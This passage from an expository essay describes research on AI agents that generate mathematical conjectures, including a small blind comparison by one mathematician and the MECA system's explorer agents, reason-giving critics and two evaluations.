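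*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* reports a small test in which a research mathematician compared pairs of conjectures based on 12 of their own papers, without knowing which method had produced each conjecture. In eight of the 12 cases, the mathematician preferred the conjecture from an agent that had first mapped how earlier theorems build on one another. The majority of three language-model judges agreed with the mathematician in nine cases, which is encouraging, although the test covers only one expert's taste in conjectures.

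### MECA and its critics

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a conjecture generator whose critics must give reasons. The system doesn't train a model, but its critics decide which conjectures survive, and a trainer could use those decisions as a reward.

In MECA, explorer agents develop each conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it. They record each argument's assumptions, conclusions and gaps. For example, one argument shows that two optimisation methods take nearly the same step if they treat curvature similarly. The argument works only in a region where the curvature assumptions hold, so it still needs a proof that both steps stay in that region.

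One critic checks the mathematics by working through a concrete case. Another finds the closest known result and judges whether the conjecture adds anything valuable beyond that result's routine consequences. It rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial variations, which should filter out much of the padding that a reward for difficulty encourages. A final critic sees the conjecture without the supporting arguments and has to explain what a proof, a disproof or partial progress would be worth.

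In the first of two assessments, Long and colleagues gave MECA material from seven earlier papers and scored how closely it reconstructed the main result of a later one. Across 20 cases, it averaged 69.0 points out of 100, compared with 48.0 for a simpler system that drafted, checked and revised its conjectures. However, the researchers chose the earlier papers with the later result in mind, so MECA did not have to find the promising area itself. The language models behind both systems may also have been trained on some of the later papers.

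Second, Long and colleagues gave 100 of MECA's new conjectures to an automated prover for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. They judged that 44 of the unresolved ones were well posed but too hard for the prover, and that the other ten had problems such as missing assumptions. So most of the conjectures were precise enough to work on, and many were difficult. But a pointless conjecture can also be precise and difficult, so neither test shows whether the critics were right about value.

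MECA's critics might have judged Galois's question better than citations did, because it goes well beyond Abel's proof, the closest known result in 1831. But MECA fixes the central object of a conjecture before the explorers start, and they cannot change it. If that object were equations, MECA could use groups in an argument about equations but could not go on to make conjectures about groups themselves.
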